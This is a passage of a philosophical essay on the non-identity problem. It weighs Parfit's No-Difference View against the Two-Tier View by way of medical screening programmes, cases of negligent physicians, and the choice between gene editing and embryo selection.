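The comparison is also a poor guide for the planners. Private donors may be free to keep their own money, but the planners must spend a public budget on one programme or the other. Suppose that Preconception Testing would prevent 10,000 cases of the disability and Pregnancy Testing only one. Boonin could agree that funding Preconception Testing would have a far better outcome. But if we set aside the effects on parents, cancelling it would be worse for no one, so his principle implies that the planners would do nothing wrong by choosing Pregnancy Testing, which would help a single child.

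### Harms and rights without a comparison

Other philosophers think that we can harm people without making them worse off than they would have been. Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman think we harm someone if we cause them to be in a bad condition, such as pain or impaired functioning, even if they would otherwise never have existed. Molly Gardner still uses a comparison, but she asks whether the person would be better off if they existed without the condition. Similarly, defenders of rights-based accounts say that it can be wrong to create someone with a right that nobody can fulfil.

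Parfit objects to all such accounts by comparing Clare with Sarah. Whenever Sarah conceives, her child will have the disease that kills at forty. The child's life would be well worth living, and Sarah and her husband have no chance to adopt. Most of us think it would not be wrong for Sarah to have a child. Yet if Clare conceives now, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. Parfit concludes that if Clare acts wrongly and Sarah does not, this must be because Clare, unlike Sarah, could have had a different child who would have lived to eighty, and not because of what Clare does to her child.

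One reply is that both women might harm their children, but only Sarah has a good justification, since she cannot have a child in any other way. Similarly, a surgeon who leaves a scar may be justified only if there was no other way to operate. A better alternative would then matter because it removes Clare's justification, and we would not have to count benefits to a child who never exists.

Parfit's case of Lesser Depletion is harder for these accounts. Here the people of later centuries are much better off than we are, though not as well off as other people would have been under Conservation. It is difficult to say that they are in a harmed condition or have a right to an even higher quality of life. If there is still a reason against the policy, it must rest on something other than harm or rights.

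Applied to the two programmes, a non-comparative account of harm at first seems to support the No-Difference View. Whichever programme the planners cancel, 1,000 children have the same disability, so the number and size of the harms are equal. (Strictly, the planners fail to prevent these harms and do not cause them, but this is true of both cancellations.)

The two groups still differ in a way that could matter. If the planners cancel Preconception Testing, the affected children receive everything good in their lives along with the disability, whereas the children affected by cancelling Pregnancy Testing receive only the disability, since they would have existed anyway. Anyone who thinks benefits can help to justify a harm will find it harder to defend cancelling Pregnancy Testing. Shiffrin would resist this, because she denies that we may harm people without their consent merely to give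 them a benefit. But to accept the No-Difference View, even she would need to say that the comparative loss to the children of the couples with Condition J adds nothing to their complaint.

*Creating Human Beings* adapts an approach from the philosopher Melinda Roberts that also distinguishes between the programmes. Before we choose a climate policy, any particular person who might live a century from now is extremely unlikely to exist, and about equally unlikely under every policy. That person's expected wellbeing is lower if we pollute, so people who do come to exist on a polluted planet can complain that we wronged them. This may explain the reason against Depletion, but it does not help with Condition K. A child conceived while the mother has the condition had no chance of being born without the disability, so no one deprived that child of a better prospect.

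### Could it be the same child?

We naturally say that waiting two months would be better for a woman's child. If this were literally true, both programmes would benefit 1,000 children by 30 units each, and even a narrow principle would rank the programmes equally.

Wolf (2009), in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, argues that for moral purposes we can treat a couple's fourth child as the same person whenever they conceive the child. He thinks there are several concepts of identity and we should choose the one that suits our purpose. If a will leaves money to John and Mitzi's fourth child, it does not matter whether they conceive that child today or in two months. Wolf thinks the same is true of what the parents owe their fourth child. He adds that we often owe duties to whoever fits a description. For example, a man who rolls boulders down a mountain for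 fun owes it to anyone who may be on the path below to stop.

Williams reaches a similar result through David Lewis's counterpart theory. On this theory, you might have been a doctor if some other possible world contains a doctor who resembles you closely enough, in the relevant respects, to be your counterpart. Williams suggests that before birth these respects include biology, environment and the parents' decision. The child a couple would have conceived after waiting could then be a counterpart of the child they conceive at once, so they could harm the earlier child by not waiting.

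Parfit had considered the simple version of this proposal in 1984. He accepted that conceiving now is, in one sense, worse for "her child", because the phrase can cover any child the woman might have. But in that sense it doesn't refer to a particular person, and the familiar objection to making someone worse off is about particular people. He compared this to crediting a general with military skill because he ensures that his side always wins, when he does so by changing sides whenever he is about to lose.

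Parfit also thought it absurd to identify people by descriptions such as "his mother's second child". On that view, if Parfit's mother had not conceived him when she did, her next child would have been her second, so Parfit would have been his own younger sister. Wolf answers that his claim is only about which concept is relevant when we assign responsibility, not about identity in general.

The boulder example shows why this answer is not enough. A hiker whose foot is crushed is owed care as "anyone on the path", but she has a complaint because she has suffered a loss, as her own foot would otherwise have been unharmed. A child of a woman with Condition K fits the description "the couple's next child" but has suffered no such loss.

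Wolf also chooses his concept of identity to fit the No-Difference View. He finds Parfit's medical example compelling and assumes from the start that the view is true, so someone who would rather fund Pregnancy Testing has no reason to choose the same concept.

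## The view that benefits to particular people count for more

Supporters of the Two-Tier View need to say how many extra cases Preconception Testing must prevent before they would fund it. The answer depends on *w*, the weight of a comparative benefit relative to an equally large gain that comes from a different person existing. On the Two-Tier View, *w* is greater than 1. Suppose again that a life without the disability is worth 100 and a life with it is worth 70. Pregnancy Testing prevents 1,000 cases, so its benefits count for 1,000 × 30 × *w*. If Preconception Testing prevents *n* cases, its benefits count for *n* × 30. It is therefore the better programme only if *n* is greater than 1,000*w*.

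On the No-Difference View, *w* is 1, so 1,001 cases would be enough. If *w* is 2, Preconception Testing must prevent more than 2,000 cases. On the Great Difference View, no number of cases would justify choosing Preconception Testing, so no finite *w* is large enough. Wilkinson notes that Parfit tried a weight of two in *On What Matters* (2011), but gave no reason for that figure and later rejected the Two-Tier View.

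### The Negligent Physician

In *Wrongful Life*, McMahan (2001) describes two cases of medical negligence. In the Preconception Case, a couple ask a physician to screen them for a genetic defect that causes moderately severe cognitive impairment. The physician screens them negligently and tells them there is no risk, and they conceive a child with the impairment. If the physician had screened them properly, they would have had the man's sperm treated and used IVF, and so would have had a different child. In the Prenatal Case, a physician negligently prescribes a drug to a woman who is eight months pregnant. The drug damages the fetus's brain, and her child has a similar impairment.

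Most of us think that the physician in the Prenatal Case owes the child compensation. McMahan argues that Parfit's 1984 view can't explain why. If the objection to the physician's conduct is impersonal in both cases, it is only that a worse-off person exists where a better-off one could have. The child is then not a victim, and there is no particular reason for the physician to pay the child rather than someone else.

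This argument shows that there are two kinds of reason, but not that one is stronger. McMahan accepts this. He prefers what he calls the Encompassing Account. On this account, the objection in the Prenatal Case is that the drug was worse for the child, and the objection in the Preconception Case is impersonal. The first objection is at least as strong as the second, but may be no stronger. So we could accept everything McMahan says about compensation and still judge the two medical programmes equally worthwhile.

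McMahan does offer one reason to give extra weight to benefits to particular people. The child in the Prenatal Case could truthfully think, "It could have been better for me." The child in the Preconception Case could think only that a better-off person might have existed instead, which is true of almost everyone and not very disturbing. The point holds even if neither child has the thought, so it also applies to Parfit's J children, who don't know that doctors could have cured them. But McMahan finds it hard to believe that, even if we accept this reasoning, the moral difference between the two cases is more than very slight.

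According to Wilkinson, the bioethicists Tony Hope and John McMillan think there is stronger reason to prevent 100 cases of deafness in children who will exist anyway than to prevent 100 cases where prevention means that different children are born. This is a clear statement of the Two-Tier View, but anyone who shares Parfit's reaction to the Medical Programmes will disagree.

Some people also worry that the No-Difference View would justify too much interference in reproduction. We usually think that doctors may override parents who refuse a treatment their child needs to avoid a serious disability. If the reason to prevent the disability is just as strong before conception, the state might seem entitled to pressure couples to select which children they have. I don't think this follows. Two aims can be equally important even though pursuing one requires a much greater intrusion, and telling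 people when to conceive or which embryo to implant is a serious intrusion.

### How much more?

The difference between the Prenatal and Preconception Cases seems slight, but McMahan thinks it is large in other cases. Failing to save a child who would have lived another seventy years seems much worse than failing to create a child who would have lived for seventy years, though roughly the same amount of good life is lost. He asks why the extra weight should vary so much and says he has no answer. Wilkinson adds that no defender of the Two-Tier View has managed to say how large the weight is. Perhaps the two kinds of reason are too different to compare precisely.

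McMahan's comparison may seem a bigger problem for the No-Difference View than it is. If we fail to create a child, there is one fewer person, so this is not a Same Number Choice. Parfit could agree that saving a life matters more than adding one and still hold that it makes no difference which people have the better lives. A supporter of the Two-Tier View needs at least a rough value for *w*. If Preconception Testing would prevent 1,500 cases, the planners should fund it if *w* is 1.2 but not if *w* is 2.

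Giving extra weight to benefits to particular people would also make some strange behaviour count as an improvement. Wilkinson imagines a pharmaceutical company whose drug occasionally causes birth defects. The company adds a harmless ingredient that changes when women ovulate, so that any child the drug damages would not otherwise have existed. The number of birth defects stays the same, but the drug is no longer worse for any of the children who have them. If harms that make particular people worse off matter more, the company has made its product less objectionable, which is hard to believe.

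### Tom, Dick and Harry

Parfit's main argument against the Two-Tier View doesn't depend on the size of the weight. He imagines three outcomes in which people live to the ages shown.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | Never exists |
| B | 80 | Never exists | 60 |
| C | Never exists | 60 | 80 |

Tom exists in both A and B but lives twenty years longer in B, a comparative benefit that counts for 20*w*. A also contains Dick, who lives to 80, while B instead contains Harry, who lives to 60. This twenty-year difference favours A, but it counts for only 20 because Dick and Harry are different people. If *w* is greater than 1, B is better than A.

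The same reasoning applies to the other pairs. Harry exists in both B and C and lives twenty years longer in C, so C is better than B. Dick exists in both C and A and lives twenty years longer in A, so A is better than C. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, even if *w* is only 1.01. If *w* is exactly 1, all three are equally good. That seems right, since each contains one person who lives to 80 and one who lives to 60.

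Supporters of the Two-Tier View might reply that "better than" can go round in a circle, as it does when each of three sports teams always beats one of the others. Parfit thinks this would leave us unsure what to do, because a series of changes, each for the better, could make the world worse than it was at the start. Wilkinson adapts one of his cases to show how. A couple will implant two embryos and can choose between these pairs:

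- Option 1: Embryo A will live for 70 years and Embryo B for 40.
- Option 2: Embryo B, after genetic modification, will live for 80 years and Embryo C for 10.
- Option 3: Embryo C, after genetic modification, will live for 50 years and Embryo D for 20.

Suppose that *w* is 2. Moving from Option 1 to Option 2 gives B forty more years, which count as 80, and replaces A's seventy years with C's ten, a loss of 60. So Option 2 is better. Moving to Option 3 gives C forty more years and replaces B's eighty with D's twenty, so Option 3 is better still. These two improvements reduce the total from 110 years of life to 70. Nobody exists in both Option 1 and Option 3, so Option 1 is clearly better when we compare the two directly.

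In *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases*, the philosopher Tomi Francis generalises Parfit's argument. Francis starts from the claim that it is better for a better-off person to exist than for a different, worse-off person to exist, whoever else exists. Most supporters of the Two-Tier View accept this. Francis then assumes that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Francis also assumes that how two outcomes compare does not depend on what other options there are. Together, these claims imply that two outcomes are equally good whenever they contain the same number of people at each level of wellbeing.

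In the medical case, we can imagine a third outcome in which all 2,000 couples have entirely different children and 1,000 of those children have the disability. No child exists both in this outcome and in the outcome of Pregnancy Testing, so there are no comparative benefits or harms to give extra weight to, and the two outcomes are equally good. The same is true of the third outcome and the outcome of Preconception Testing. If both programmes' outcomes are as good as the third, they are as good as each other.

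This supplies the premise missing from Parfit's 1984 argument, which took for granted that it doesn't matter who lives at each level. A supporter of the Two-Tier View can still reject one of the two assumptions, which Francis does not defend in the paper.

### Temkin's suggestion

The philosopher Larry Temkin suggested giving up the assumption that other options don't affect how two outcomes compare. On this view, if only A and B are possible, A is worse than B, because it is worse for Tom and better for no one. If C is possible too, all three outcomes are equally good, because each is worse for one person than some alternative, and by the same amount.

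Parfit replies that how good an outcome is cannot depend on what we can bring about. It would be better if ten people's lives were saved than if five were, whether or not anyone could save them. In the same way, if A is worse than B, A doesn't become as good as B because someone discovers a way to bring about C.

But Parfit agrees that what we *ought to do* can depend on our options. If you could save a stranger only by risking your own life, it would not be wrong to do nothing. But if you could save two strangers at the same risk, it would be wrong to take the risk and save only one. Parfit therefore suggests that Temkin could restate his proposal as a claim about acts. When only A and B are possible, Tom has a justified complaint if we choose A. When all three are possible, none of the three people has a justified complaint against any choice, because each choice would be similarly worse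 for one of them than some alternative.

This leaves room for a Two-Tier View about acts, on which the J children's complaint could settle the choice between the two programmes. The circle of Tom, Dick and Harry does not refute that view, but its supporters would need to explain why such a complaint matters when the outcomes are equally good, and how much it matters.

### Jack, Jane and Sally

Another of Parfit's cases bears on that question. In one outcome, Jack lives to 70 and Jane lives to 80. In the other, Jack lives to 71 and Sally lives to 60, while Jane never exists. If none of them exists yet, it seems better for Jack to live one year less and for the other person to live twenty years more. But suppose Jack is now 70 and about to die, and we can either give him another year or cause Jane to exist later instead of Sally. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack.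 Since the outcomes have not changed, he says, we should admit that saving Jack would not make things go best.

No value of *w* fits both judgements. Choosing Jack's extra year over the twenty-year gain requires a *w* of more than 20, but preferring Jane when all three are future people requires a *w* of less than 20. The comparative benefit to Jack is one year in both cases, so something else must explain the difference between the judgements.

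Wilkinson proposes that the explanation is a special duty to Jack. In Wilkinson's version of the case, Jack has just turned sixty and his doctor makes the choice. On his view, we have more reason to give a comparative benefit than an equal non-comparative one only if, and to the extent that, we have special obligations to the person who would receive it. These obligations might come from a professional role or from a relationship such as parenthood. A philanthropist with no connection to Jack would have no such obligation and, Wilkinson thinks, would have much more reason to pay for the screening that leads to Jane's birth.

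This explains why the extra weight varies so much. It also implies that the planners should treat the Medical Programmes as equal except in numbers, and choose whichever would help more children, even if the difference is small. Because of the year's delay, they are choosing for children who have not been conceived, and they have no special relationship with any of them. A doctor may still put an existing patient first, and parents may have special reasons to benefit a particular child of their own. Wilkinson credits McMahan with pointing out that we could just as well describe this position as a No-Difference View with special duties added.

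The philanthropist is the least convincing part of the proposal. If Jack is about to die, many people would think a stranger who can help him has a strong reason to do so. Wilkinson also allows that policymakers may have special obligations to newborn babies, perhaps because governments owe more to current citizens. This would explain why a health service should test Adams's eleven-year-olds before women who hope to conceive. But if officials have special obligations to everyone alive in their country, what matters may simply be that these people already exist. Wilkinson denies that his view is only a preference for the present, since parents may have duties to children they have not yet conceived. Other philosophers doubt that these duties are strong. Wilkinson cites Thomas Douglas, who thinks parents have much weaker reasons to favour future children than existing ones.

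Hope and McMillan would object that the planners do have a duty to the particular children they could benefit, simply because those children would otherwise be worse off. Wilkinson says this is difficult to prove or refute without assuming the answer. The two versions of Jack's case show that relationships can add a great deal of weight, but not that a comparative benefit adds nothing when there is no relationship. Even a small extra weight for comparative benefits would favour Pregnancy Testing when the numbers are equal.

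Parfit worried about the practical effects of putting existing people first, even where doing so seems justified. If we save present people from harm by imposing a greater loss on future people, and each later generation does the same, the quality of life could keep falling.

### If the fetuses already exist

If we drop the year's delay, the women with Condition J are already pregnant. Do the planners now have a special duty to the children who need treatment?

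Whether benefits to particular people give the planners a reason to prefer Pregnancy Testing may depend on the moral status of a fetus. Wilkinson reports the philosopher Frances Kamm's argument that, because embryos lack a certain kind of moral status, we may treat choices that affect them much like choices about which person will exist. If so, an embryo's existence would not by itself give the planners a reason to prefer Pregnancy Testing. Wilkinson is sympathetic to the idea that duties grow with moral status and with the parents' relationship to their offspring. Parents would then have more reason to seek gene therapy for an older child than for a newborn, and more for a newborn than for a fetus.

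McMahan thinks that each of us began to exist when our brain became capable of consciousness, between about the 20th and 28th weeks of pregnancy, so he sets the Prenatal Case in the eighth month. If he is right, treatment early in pregnancy does not benefit anyone who exists at the time. But it still benefits a particular person later, because damaging an early fetus is worse for the person who develops from it. So the start of pregnancy matters if extra weight comes from duties to those who exist, but not if every comparative benefit has extra weight.

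### A harmless policy made up of harmful acts

In the Medical Programmes, it is clear which children are better off than they would otherwise have been. Tomlin (2022), in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem*, describes cases in which this depends on whether we look at a whole policy or at the acts that carry it out.

In one of them, a commander orders 2,000 soldiers to lay one landmine each. If they lay at least 1,000 mines, the families in the area will leave and have different children. Many years later, each mine seriously injures one of these children. The order isn't worse for any of these children, because without it they would never have existed. But each soldier's act is worse for one child, because if that soldier had refused, there would still have been 1,999 mines, and the same child would have existed without the injury.

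On a Two-Tier View, the 2,000 injuries have their ordinary weight when we judge the order, and *w* times that weight when we judge what the soldiers did. It seems odd that the same injuries should count for less when we judge the commander than when we judge the soldiers. The No-Difference View avoids this problem, and Wilkinson notes that Tomlin takes such cases to support that view. Wilkinson's view can also avoid the problem, provided neither the commander nor the soldiers have special duties to the children.

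Preconception Testing lacks this structure. Tomlin compares it to a policy that persuades a thousand teenagers to delay having children, where no single act could have made any of the resulting children better off.

### Valproate

The choice between early pregnancy detection and contraception for women who take valproate shows what the extra weight would mean in practice. The drug carries a risk of birth defects, and about four in ten children exposed to it in the womb have learning or developmental problems.

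Wilkinson supposes that contraception would prevent twice as many birth defects as early detection. On a simple Two-Tier View, the authority should choose contraception if *w* is less than 2 and early detection if *w* is more than 2. On Wilkinson's own view, the authority should choose contraception, and would have reason to do so even if the advantage were much smaller.

It is also hard to say how many particular children early detection would benefit. Some women might end an affected pregnancy, and others might change their plans to conceive because of the programme. The fall in birth defects would therefore include some children who were better off and some cases in which different children were born, or none, and nobody would know how many there were of each. An authority that gave extra weight to comparative benefits would need those numbers. (A real authority would also have to consider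 how much a contraception requirement restricts women's choices, which the comparison leaves out.)

### Gene editing or embryo selection

In embryo selection, doctors test the IVF embryos of a couple who carry a genetic disorder and implant one without the disorder. This changes which child is born. Gene editing would instead correct the fault in an affected embryo. Some people argue that we have more reason to edit because editing benefits a particular child.

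Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder doubt that it usually would. As Wilkinson explains, the offer of editing may lead a couple to start IVF at a particular time and clinic, and so to have a child they would not otherwise have had. If all their embryos are affected, most couples who could not edit would try another round of IVF instead of implanting an affected embryo, so the edited child would owe its existence to the editing.

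McMahan and Julian Savulescu disagree. They think we should compare editing the embryo with leaving the same embryo unedited, even if the couple would not have implanted it unedited. On that comparison, editing usually benefits a particular child. But a large enough genetic change, especially one that affects the brain, might result in a different person. If so, the Two-Tier View would give us more reason to correct a fault that requires a small genetic change than an equally harmful fault that requires a large one.

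Scientists who have carried out such procedures often describe them as saving or protecting children. The scientist He Jiankui said that gene "surgery" had protected the lives of Lulu and Nana, the twins whose embryos he edited. In *He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment and the non-identity problem*, Alonso and Savulescu (2021) question whether he saved, cured or harmed anyone, because the girls would apparently not have existed without the procedure.

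Wilkinson thinks this dispute doesn't matter for regulators, because they have no special duties to children who have not been conceived. In his view, they should judge editing and selection by how well each prevents disease and at what risk. He says much the same about fertility doctors, though he thinks they may have an extra duty not to harm the children their treatment affects. He also doubts that a negligent doctor is less to blame when the child would otherwise not have existed. In *Toombes v Mitchell* (2021), a British court found a doctor negligent for failing to advise a woman to take folate before conceiving. Her child, who was born with spina bifida, brought the claim, although everyone accepted that with proper advice the woman would have waited and had a different child.

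If parents have special duties to a particular future child, they may have more reason to edit an embryo than to select another. But those duties would also give them more reason to avoid harming that child. Editing that goes wrong could leave the child worse off than no editing, so parents who are unsure of the risks may have more reason to choose selection.
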